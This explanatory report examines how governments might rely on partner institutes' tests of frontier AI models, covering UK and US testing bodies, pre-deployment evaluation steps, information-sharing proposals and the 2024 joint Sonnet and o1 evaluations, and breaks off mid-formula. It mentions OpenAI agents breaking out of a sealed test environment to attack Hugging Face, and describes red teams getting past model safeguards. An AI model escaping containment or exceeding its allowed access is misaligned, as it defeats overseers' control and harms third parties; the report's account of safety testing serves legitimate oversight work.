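# Relying on a partner government's AI model evaluation instead of testing nationally

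## Who tests frontier AI models for governments, and what a test takes

A government relies on a partner's evaluation when it gives significant weight to another government's test of an AI model instead of running its own, while still making its own decision. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards work, meaning the measures that make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a small number of mostly American companies build. Since late 2023, several governments have set up technical institutes to run these tests, often on models the public cannot yet use. A government with a small institute, or none, has an obvious reason to use a partner's results. The value of those results depends on who did the testing and how much access and time they had.

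### The institutes and their names

The UK government launched the first institute, the AI Safety Institute, on 2 November 2023. It made the four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce permanent and kept its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, according to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and UK AISI is short for both names. Its roughly 100 employees come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour. The institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how developers train their models. It shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies,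 so a partner that reads only its publications sees only part of its findings.

The UK government said UK AISI would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute similarly judged the science too young for evaluations to work as certification. A partner government that treats a UK result as a certificate is therefore claiming more for it than the testers do.

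The American counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and in 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement reproduced in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department said that people had for too long used regulation "under the guise of national security".

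The centre has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name appears on its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in a Reuters report of 12 October 2026, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and in an Associated Press report of 8 November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The likely cause is Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". For now the two terms mean the same thing in law because only Congress can change the statutory definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). US AISI, CAISI and CAISSI are the same body, and an "SI evaluation" in an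 American document is an AI evaluation.

CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and examines rival countries' systems for backdoors. It also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and in March 2026 NIST (2026) listed support for the adoption of US AI among the centre's focus areas. A foreign government that relies on CAISSI's tests of American models is therefore relying on a body that is also responsible for promoting their adoption.

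The centre is in some disorder. The Associated Press (AP) reported that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular models had stopped. The claim about research is not quite right, because on 24 November the centre released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. (Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model's help than without it.) The draft covers methods, so it is not evidence that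 the centre has resumed publishing results on individual models.

According to The New York Times, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. Australia's opened in 2026. The US and UK bodies also belong to an international network of government institutes, founded in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other countries the newspaper lists are not necessarily members. The Network's output so far includes a list of key practices and open questions on measurement, which NIST announced.

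### From the Bletchley pledge to the 2024 memorandum

Government testing of unreleased models goes back to a political promise made on 2 November 2023, when governments and companies at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, backed a plan to test next-generation models before and after deployment. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, lists the governments as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, and the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk the day before but is not listed in the testing statement.

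The promise was loose and not backed by law. Ministers told the UK Parliament that countries had committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop state-led evaluation, and that companies would support independent testing of the next versions of their models. Each government was to build its own testing capacity and choose its own regulation, with shared testing standards as a later aim.

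Five months later the two governments with working institutes went further. On 1 April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding that took effect at once, as the department announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. According to the official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intend to:

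- work out a common way of evaluating models, covering methods, infrastructure and procedures;
- test at least one model together, choosing one that the public can already use;
- collaborate on technical safety research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

Using a publicly accessible model for the joint exercise was a modest choice, since anyone can test a released model without special permission from its developer. The institutes soon went further and ran joint pre-deployment evaluations in late 2024. The last words of the final item matter more for reliance, because an institute that gets a model under a developer's confidentiality terms can pass on to its partner only what those terms allow. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds, in its one-sentence account, that the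 two institutes will share access to models, which the official summary leaves out. Neither text commits the governments to accepting each other's findings.

### Who gets access, and on what terms

Governments still get most of their access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, each between one developer and one government. CAISI's page describes its agreements with developers as voluntary, and the centre has kept adding to them, most recently with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A developer can therefore choose which governments see a model. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it held the model back from the public because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety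 testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement. Every other government could use those findings, use American ones, or go without.

Washington has also built a second channel through its security agencies. Under Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, a small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross its threshold, and the government then asks their developers for up to 30 days of access before the first release to selected "trusted partners". Mingyan Liu criticises this design in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. This is a bigger problem for an ally, which might learn that a model crossed the threshold without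 learning what the threshold is. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would instead require developers to give the NSA access before release, for 30 days with a possible 30 more. Developers could generally deploy only if they carried out the agency's recommendations (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The bill is still in committee. An earlier bill, which the House science committee advanced in June, would write the US centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

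### A pre-deployment evaluation, step by step

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place during a limited period of access that the developer grants before public release. UK AISI's *Early lessons* predates the institute's 2025 renaming and describes an approach that the institute was still piloting. It gives durations but no financial costs or staff numbers, so the requirements described below are mostly time and exposure.

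The institute does much of its work before it sees the model. Staff write the tasks, decide how to score them, and measure how people or existing models perform on them, because a score means little without such a baseline. They then plan the experiments and the format of the report, and senior staff approve both before the model arrives. None of this takes the developer's time, and a country that has done none of it cannot catch up during a test.

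Testers need the developer to give them access to a near-final model. UK AISI wants the version meant for release and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further on chosen tasks. It asks for regular talks with the company's own evaluators and for their internal results. Providing this access takes senior engineers' time and is the riskiest part of testing for the developer, because outsiders are handling an unreleased product with its protections off. To reduce that risk, UK AISI runs penetration tests on its own systems, limits information to named people who need it, and uses code names for each company and exercise. A developer that records the testers' queries could learn the test questions, so UK AISI seeks guarantees against logging.

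The institute does its trial runs only on a development set of tasks, which it keeps separate from the set it later scores. If the testers tuned their method on the scored tasks, the model would look more capable than it is.

**Adjusting prompts and agent design.** This is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Testers rewrite prompts, change settings such as the randomness of the model's answers, try to get past safeguards, and improve the agent design, the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps. The institute can set the rules for this beforehand but cannot do the work until it has the model, so a short testing window leaves less time for elicitation, and the score is likely to be too low. UK AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

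The testers then do the full run, using the held-back tasks. A worrying result at one tier triggers testing at the next, so the amount of testing depends on what they find.

| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated question sets and tasks across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Manual elicitation, new attack methods, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
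| 3, elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes trials with human participants | Several weeks |

The tiers were an ideal, and the institute described them as a work in progress. Under them, testing a model that triggered all three in turn would take more than a month, longer than the 30 days in the American order. A single finding can take much less time. In 2026, a UK AISI team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

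**Review.** Staff check the scores, including those that other AI models assigned, against human experts' judgement. Research directors and outside advisers also comment on the work. Based on the figures for the light tier, checking and writing up can take longer than testing.

**Findings to the developer.** The institute reports its findings before release so that the developer can still act on them. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team (staff who attack models to find weaknesses), told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The developer spends engineering time on repairs and may have to delay the launch. The institute risks giving away its methods, and when it wrote *Early lessons* it was still working out how to tell a company about findings that involve national security. If even the developer may get an incomplete report, a foreign partner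 should expect one too.

The model may also change after the test. To gain time, UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but it considers how similar the two must be an open question.

### What the institutes have to spend

The usual comparison of £360 million for the UK with $10 million for the US is misleading because only the US figure is known to cover one year. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that £360 million (about $480 million) of government money backed UK AISI, but did not say over what period. The resulting 48-fold difference may therefore not reflect the difference in annual budgets.

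The Associated Press reported that the US centre's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI, or £60 million at the newspaper's exchange rate. At that level of spending, £360 million would last six years, so it is almost certainly a multi-year total, and eight to one is the fairer ratio for comparing annual budgets.

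Salaries account for only part of the British spending. Staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000, so a hundred people at the cap would cost £14.5 million before pensions and taxes, about a quarter of the estimated annual budget. The American $10 million is one centre's allocation and excludes the NSA's classified benchmarking, so the eight-to-one ratio compares two institutes and probably understates what the US government as a whole spends on testing models.

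## What developers and governments mean by "test once, share results"

A developer that lets several governments test an unreleased model has to arrange access, answer questions and guard against leaks separately for each one. "Test once, share results" is a proposal to reduce this duplication by having one institute test the model and the others use its findings. Supporters mean different things by the phrase, and how much a government would give up depends on which version it agrees to.

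### Who complained, and about what

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico in 2024 that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's main relationship was with US AISI. He objected to repeated demands but did not propose that US AISI share its results with other governments, so the British government would have learned nothing about Meta's models by simply accepting his argument.

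Politico also reported, citing four people close to the matter, that neither Meta nor OpenAI had given UK AISI access to its next models before release. If so, Clegg was describing a burden that Meta expected but had not yet faced. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", although his company was working with UK AISI on how to do it.

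Developers had already raised a different complaint, which the Financial Times reported in February 2024. According to Gale's (2024) summary of the report, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, companies wanted to know how long UK AISI's tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, and they urged it to hurry. People close to the companies pointed out that the firms had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed to government testing before release and that his institute was putting this into practice. These developers found a single tester slow and unclear, so relying on a partner would help them only if the partner was quicker and clearer.

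According to Campus Technology's *U.S. and U.K. to Collaborate on AI Safety Testing Frameworks* (2024), Anthropic called in March 2024 for an industry-wide standard testing process run by reputable third parties, and urged governments to start testing programmes immediately. Each government could still carry out a common process itself.

The wording closest to "test once, share results" came from Scale AI, which mainly supplies training data to AI developers but also sells testing. In February 2025 it announced an agreement with US AISI under which model builders could "test their models once and share results" with institutes around the world "if desired". According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the two would design the tests together and Scale would run them, making it the first outside evaluator that US AISI had authorised to assess models on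 its behalf.

This offer is weaker than it sounds for two reasons. The developer would decide who saw the results, and could withhold them even from US AISI. Scale's example subjects were mathematics, reasoning and AI coding, whereas governments mostly want early access to check whether a model could help someone with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons.

Scale also had a commercial interest in arguing that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing infrastructure of their own. It later signed a memorandum with South Korea's institute (Scale AI, 2025). In a subsequent text, Scale argued that the US government still lacked "a standing, independent evaluation capability" and depended too heavily on developers to disclose the risks of their own systems. This argument also serves Scale's commercial interest, but if it is correct, the government Clegg preferred as his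 main tester was not equipped for the job.

By 2026 the argument had moved from single companies to the whole system. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, warned that companies could face overlapping evaluation regimes if governments developed competing standards. At a G7 summit in France that year, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly asked world leaders for a US-led coalition to set binding rules and safety standards, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. A single set of rules would remove conflicting demands but would not settle who runs the tests.

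Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, told The New York Times in 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" because that is a job for democratic institutions. This common political argument is a good one against letting developers test their own models, but not against relying on a partner, since a test by an allied democracy meets Sunak's condition as well as a national one does.

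### What governments have agreed to

None of the main international agreements promises that one test will be enough for everyone. The Bletchley plan pointed towards duplicate testing, since each government was to build its own testing capacity.

Governments came closer to "test once, share results" at the Seoul summit in 2024, where they agreed to build a network of institutes and to promote "complementarity and interoperability" between them. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Seoul Statement does not define the goals or mechanisms and says only that cooperation "may include" activities such as exchanging evaluations or developing them together. Complementarity could mean that each institute tests something different, but no government committed to this.

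At the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, members committed to share research findings, results from domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools, all "as appropriate" (Thurnherr, 2025, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*). The commitment goes further than sharing methods because it covers results, but "as appropriate" lets each institute decide what to share. After members' later discussions in San Diego, UK AISI reported that what evaluators should share was still an open question, though a less pressing one for harmless abilities that public benchmarks measure. Members also did not agree on how flexible a common report template should be.

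Governments are still investing in their own evaluation capacity. The European Commission's July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI aims to strengthen European evaluation capabilities. The US and the EU have committed to pursuing a mutual recognition agreement, but on cybersecurity rather than tests of AI models.

### Six arrangements that the slogan can describe

The table puts the possible meanings in rising order of commitment to the partner.

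| Arrangement | What the institutes do | What the developer avoids | What the receiving government gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Exchange test designs, software and scoring rules | Learning a new procedure for each institute, though every institute still tests | Very little, but it may copy a partner's blind spots |
| Sharing findings | Pass on results | Nothing, unless the recipient then drops a test | Nothing formally, but it sees only what the partner and the developer release |
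| Joint evaluation | Test the same model in the same period and report together | Separate access periods and separate reports | Its own timetable and sole control of the report |
| Division of labour | Each run different tests, and all use the results | Repeat tests for the same danger | First-hand evidence on the dangers that partners cover |
| Reliance | One tests, and another gives the result significant weight in place of its own test | The second test, though perhaps not follow-up questions | First-hand evidence, while it keeps the decision and the responsibility |
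| Recognition | One tests, and another accepts the result as equivalent under an agreed rule | Any second assessment | The freedom to reassess each case |

Institutes already share methods. UK AISI built Inspect, its evaluation software, for both its own and outside use, and has published the code. According to UK AISI, members of the Network have also been writing up common practices, such as how to iterate on elicitation and which logs to keep. Sharing methods saves developers little time, because each institute still needs access to the model.

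Published findings can be useful well beyond government. Security experts, for example, widely cited UK AISI's results on Mythos. The institute withholds other results because they often contain sensitive material, according to UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

Under a division of labour, a government gives up more over time. An institute that leaves biological testing to a partner for several years will probably lose its biologists, which will make it harder to judge the partner's work or resume the testing itself.

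A joint evaluation commits a government to less than recognition does, but it takes far more staff because both institutes have to test. A government with few specialists therefore cannot start with joint evaluations and work up to greater commitments. Apart from borrowing methods and reading published findings, it has enough staff only for reliance and recognition, which require the most trust in its partner.

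### How medicines regulators define reliance and recognition

Medicines regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to sell one drug in many countries. The World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) gives the standard definitions of the terms they use. Under reliance, an authority "takes into account and gives significant weight to assessments" by another authority or trusted institution in reaching its own decision. It remains independent and is accountable for that decision.

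Recognition is "acceptance of the regulatory decision of another regulator or trusted institution". WHO (2021) treats it as a more formal kind of reliance that removes the need for further assessment and usually requires binding legal provisions. The accepting authority should have evidence that meeting the other's requirements is enough to meet its own. Reliance and recognition can both be one-way. Mutual recognition takes a lot of time and money to set up, because each side must first assess the other's system and show that the two are equivalent.

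Reliance also comes in degrees. WHO sets out four, with increasing work for the relying authority:

- checking that the product is the same one the other authority assessed, which WHO requires in every case;
- confirming that the findings apply in the relying country, where patients or climate may differ;
- making a shortened assessment of the data, with the other authority's report as a guide;
- sharing the assessment, for example by giving different parts of the file to different authorities.

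For AI, a government relying on a partner's test would first check whether the partner tested the same model that the developer released. Sharing an assessment corresponds to evaluating a model jointly or dividing the work, so WHO would count both as kinds of mutual reliance.

Recognition fits AI testing less well because it requires a decision to recognise, such as a medicines regulator's approval or refusal of a drug, and UK AISI certifies nothing. A partner could instead recognise a measurement, such as a finding that a model has reached a certain level of hacking skill. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) suggests that the two bodies align how they set and measure risk thresholds, with the aim of mutually recognising risk measurements. Each side could then accept the other's measurements and still decide for itself how to respond.

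Even medicines regulators, who do have decisions to exchange, rarely go as far as recognition. According to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, only Mexico, the UK and New Zealand use recognition among medium and large authorities, while several established authorities now practise reliance.

### What institutes can pass to one another

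A government can rely only on what its partner is willing to hand over. Lara Thurnherr, of King's College London, has proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the rest of the Network. If a piece of information would be useful to share, the institute asks two questions about it. Does it include sensitive proprietary material? Could it advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks if it leaked? Two clear noes mean that the institute shares it by default. A clear yes to either means that the institute withholds it from the Network for now, though it might still give it to a trusted ally. Anything unclear goes to a case-by-case decision. Thurnherr sorts the main kinds of information as follows:

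- **"No brainers"**: lessons on how to run an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
- **"Gray area"**: unfinished research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, results of tests on released models, and results of pre-deployment evaluations once the model is out.
- **"High trust"**: results of pre-deployment evaluations before the model is out, access to unreleased models, developers' proprietary information, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

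The same test result thus changes category when the model is released. Before release, a leak could help the developer's competitors or a rival state, and developers might stop cooperating if they feared leaks. After release the risk is smaller, but detailed results could still damage the relationship with the developer. Under this scheme, an ordinary member of the Network would get no early results by default, so it could not count on having them in time to press for changes before launch. It might see them after launch, when they could still help with decisions such as whether its public agencies should use the model.

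Thurnherr puts detailed testing methods in the grey area because a full account of how testers drew dangerous abilities out of a model could teach others to do the same. But a government that receives a score without the method cannot tell whether a low score means the model is harmless or the test was weak. It would then be relying on the partner's reputation.

Her exception for trusted allies offers one way around this, through a bilateral agreement with strict confidentiality. Another comes from medicines regulation, where WHO advises that if an authority has published no report on a drug, the manufacturer should supply the report if it has one. An AI developer could likewise pass on the findings an institute gave it, since it owns most of the secrets involved. But it would have a reason to pass on only the favourable ones, so the relying government would need the partner to confirm that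 the report was complete.

Thurnherr calls the framework tentative and expects it to need frequent changes. Its categories are broad, and it rests on her judgement of the risks rather than a record of leaks. She wrote it from the point of view of the two institutes that hold the information, so its criteria do not include what a receiving government needs. If the law required developers to cooperate, an institute would have less to fear from annoying them, which would weaken one of her main reasons for caution.

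IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposes sorting the recipients of information into tiers of membership, with countries that have established institutes at the core. Combined with Thurnherr's categories of information, these tiers would probably leave the least information for the countries with the smallest institutes, which most need to rely on others.

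### Whether several institutes should test the same model

Supporters of reliance point out that every extra test takes up the time of senior engineers at the developer and specialists at the institute. UK AISI argues, however, that the science becomes richer with every party that evaluates AI systems rigorously, and that there is "immense and compound value" in approaching the problem from several angles. Thurnherr, who favours sharing, concedes that duplication can be important in a young field and that institutes that avoid it altogether could create a research "monoculture" in which everyone depends on the same methods. Neither counts the flaws that a second tester has caught after a first one missed them, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

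The value of repeating a test surely depends on the kind of test. Automated question sets, run on the same model with the same settings, should give much the same score whoever runs them, so repeating them adds little, though it takes only a few days. Repeating expert red teaming is more useful. UK AISI says that it usually tests each scenario only once, so a team that overlooks a line of attack will probably report that the model is safer than it is. A second team has a real chance of finding something new. Red teaming is also slow and expensive, so governments would save the most time and money by relying on each other's red teaming, even though it is the kind of test most worth repeating.

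The security argument for reliance is that fewer tests would mean fewer opportunities for an accident, since each extra tester handles a model with some of its protections off. OpenAI says it has given outside organisations early versions of models, and that those testing for cyber and biological dangers worked both with and without safety mitigations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

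But adding a tester does not require making another copy of the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms one developer gave its outside evaluators. They used the model through the company's own interface, with the safety filters disabled and a cap on the number of requests, and the longest continuous access was between three and five weeks. The model stayed with the developer, so the added risk was that someone might steal or misuse an evaluator's login. That is a smaller risk than losing the model itself, though the developer had agreed not to log the evaluators' queries, which would make misuse harder to spot. Moreover, the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own testing, which would continue no matter how few governments tested.

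The shortage of specialists is a stronger reason to rely on a partner's evaluation. Few people can design a good test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon, and governments compete with developers to hire them. WHO recommends reliance, even to well-resourced authorities, because it frees staff for work that nobody else can do. An AI institute might use that time to test how a model behaves in a particular public service. Christina Knight, a former adviser at US AISI who now works for Scale AI, told Lawfare that tests of the underlying model cannot guarantee safety in later use, because safety depends on who uses the model and how. Repeating those tests nationally would not solve that problem.

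Relying on a partner's evaluation saves less than it appears to, because reading one critically also takes expertise. WHO says that reliance usually needs senior staff who can apply foreign findings to local conditions, and that it takes time and money before it saves any. If every government but one stopped testing, fewer people would learn to do it, and the remaining institute's mistakes would affect every government that relied on it.

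Supporters argue that shared results help small institutes enter the field. Thurnherr expects that early access to research, methods and software would let more institutes contribute new work instead of repeating old work. Experience with regulating medicines gives some reason for doubt. *Good reliance practices* says that reliance does not imply dependence, but *Trust Beyond Borders* questions how much independence regulators in poorer countries keep when limited resources lead them to rely on a few trusted agencies, mostly in Europe and North America. Similarly, an AI institute that never runs difficult tests may find it hard to dispute the results of a partner that does.

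Running its own tests would not make a government fully independent, because it would still need access to the model and could lose it. In June 2026, shortly after the EU had negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, a US export control directive led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, for all users. The German Marshall Fund reports that access to Mythos 5 returned on 30 June only for approved US government organisations and members of Anthropic's security partnership. Most governments have never had such access, so the argument for a second tester applies mainly to the few that could do the testing.

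## Reading the joint US–UK evaluations of late 2024

In late 2024 the American and British institutes both tested two AI models before release and reported the results together. Each institute ran its own tests in every domain the two covered, so these exercises are a weaker precedent for relying on a partner than they may appear. The first model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and the institutes reported on 19 November. The second was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI released it on 5 December, and the institutes reported on 18 December. Both models are long out of date, so their scores matter here only as a record of how two governments tested the same models.

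### How the exercises ran

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that each "ran independent tests" and that they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They used the same wording for o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their two shorter public summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, use the phrase "separate but complementary tests". MLex, a trade news service, was more sceptical. The headline of its *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) has "joint" in quotation marks, and the text refers to parallel testing.

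Staff at both institutes did trial runs, adjusted prompts and software, and then ran the full set of tasks. The early version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff changed the agent design to help it recover from errors and ran everything again. They warned that a version of o1 better optimised for tool use might score higher.

Both institutes used the same basic agent design. The software sends the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposes a command, and the software runs it in a sealed virtual computer and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. For the Sonnet exercise, the institutes had tuned these agents mainly to Anthropic's models. For o1's software tests, UK AISI fixed serious faults after trial runs on Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Differences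 between o1's and Sonnet's results may therefore partly reflect how well the test software suited each model.

The institutes reported every score alongside scores for "reference models" that the public could already use, because a government mostly wants to know how much a new model adds to existing dangers. They compared Sonnet with Anthropic's June 2024 version of the same model, GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an earlier release of o1. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. Both institutes gave each developer their initial findings before it released its model.

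### Who tested what

| Domain | US AISI's tests | UK AISI's tests | What the institutes published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Both models: 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark | Both models, with no details of the tests | US results only |
| Cyber | Both models: Cybench, 40 public hacking tasks | Both models: 47 hacking tasks, 15 public and 32 private. Sonnet only: expert probing on three tasks | Results from both |
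| Software and AI development | Both models: tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark | Both models: its own suite, about half of it adapted from METR, a non-profit evaluator | Results from both |
| Safeguards | Sonnet only: one public set of harmful requests | Sonnet only: three sets of harmful requests, partly private | Results from both, without details of the attacks |

**Biology.** UK AISI ran its own biology tests, although the o1 report has only an American biology section. For both models, the institutes wrote that they had each assessed biology and that UK AISI was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

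US AISI and UK AISI compared the upgraded Sonnet with PhD-level experts on the same five sets of questions. The experts had used software tools on two of the sets, so US AISI gave the model a programming environment with biology packages. With these tools, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Sonnet matched them at reading tables and fell well short on laboratory protocols, gene cloning and scientific figures. US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 matched the experts only on tables, although it did as well as them on the 33 cloning questions when testers took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts. US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, partly because o1's answers were often off by one.

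The American tests of Sonnet covered practical research tasks but not knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI was also unsure how o1's scores translated into real-world risk. A third government that wanted to know whether either model could help build a weapon would have learned little from the published results. The withheld British findings may be more informative, but nobody outside the governments can check them.

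**Software and AI development.** In MLAgentBench, an agent tries to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model. US AISI scored each attempt from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result). The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best reference model. o1 averaged 48%, compared with 49% for its best reference model. In UK AISI's suite, Sonnet succeeded on 66% of software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the best reference model. o1 succeeded on 50%, compared with 67% for its best reference model.

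About 7 of the 17 points in that last gap came from one group of tasks, in which an agent must use tools that may be faulty and correct their mistakes. o1 succeeded on 24% of attempts at these tasks and Sonnet on 72%, a difference of 48 points that UK AISI averaged across seven groups of software tasks. The early o1's trouble with tools may explain part of the difference. If so, the score reflects a fault in the test version more than the ability of the model that OpenAI released.

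**Safeguards.** Both institutes tried to get the upgraded Sonnet to answer requests it should refuse, and both succeeded with most of them. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop a determined person, and both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. They tested only the safeguards built into the model, not any other measures Anthropic might use to prevent misuse. Neither institute reported a safeguard test of o1, possibly because the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for release.

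The institutes' percentages cannot be compared directly because they scored their attacks differently, even though both used the same three categories of one public set of requests. UK AISI recorded whether the model complied, and its staff agreed with the automated judge on more than 90% of the answers they checked. US AISI graded how helpful the answer was, from 1 to 5. Its automated grader gave the same mark as staff on 32 of 50 trial answers and was within one point on 47.

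A partner's safeguard test also reflects the partner's view of what a model should refuse. UK AISI wrote one set of test requests in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that ideas of acceptable use differ between their countries. A third country with different laws on drugs or self-harm, for example, would have to check whether the requests match its own concerns.

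### Cyber results that point in opposite directions

The cyber tests are the easiest to compare because both institutes used the same kind of task and the same measure. In a "capture the flag" task, the agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Scoring is automatic because the agent either submits the right string or does not. Each model had ten attempts at every task, and the main result was Pass@10, the share of tasks it solved at least once.

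US AISI's 40 tasks came from four professional-level competitions. The first human team to solve the easiest task took two minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took almost 25 hours. UK AISI's experts graded their 47 tasks by the skill each required. Most are at the two lowest levels, which are "technical non-expert" (someone like a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security) and "cybersecurity apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional experience). Only two tasks require an expert.

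| Model and suite | Its score | Best reference model | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Sonnet, UK easiest level (29 tasks) | 90% (26 tasks) | 82% (24 tasks) | 2 tasks ahead | 9 points |
| Upgraded Sonnet, US suite (40 tasks) | 32.5% (13 tasks) | 35% (14 tasks) | 1 task behind | 11 points |
| o1, UK easiest level (29 tasks) | 79% (23 tasks) | 90% (26 tasks) | 3 tasks behind | 10 points |
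| o1, US suite (40 tasks) | 45% (18 tasks) | 35% (14 tasks) | 4 tasks ahead | 11 points |

The institutes published the percentages. The task counts in the British rows are calculated from them. The o1 report does not include the number of tasks at the easiest level, but 23 and 26 out of 29 fit its figures. The last column is calculated from the scores.

The British suite put the new Sonnet model ahead of its rivals, while the American suite put it slightly behind. The o1 results were the reverse, so a government that received only the American result would have concluded that OpenAI had taken a clear step forward in hacking ability, while one that received only the British result would have seen a small step back.

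### How much of the difference is noise

US AISI and UK AISI explained that their margins of error mainly reflect which tasks happened to be in the suite. A different 40 tasks would have given a different score. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move for this reason. US AISI and UK AISI calculated it by taking the standard deviation of a model's results across N tasks and dividing by the square root of N − 1. When every task counts as solved (1) or not solved (0), and the model solves a share p of them, that comes to:

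standard error = √(p × (1 − p)) ÷ √(N − 1)

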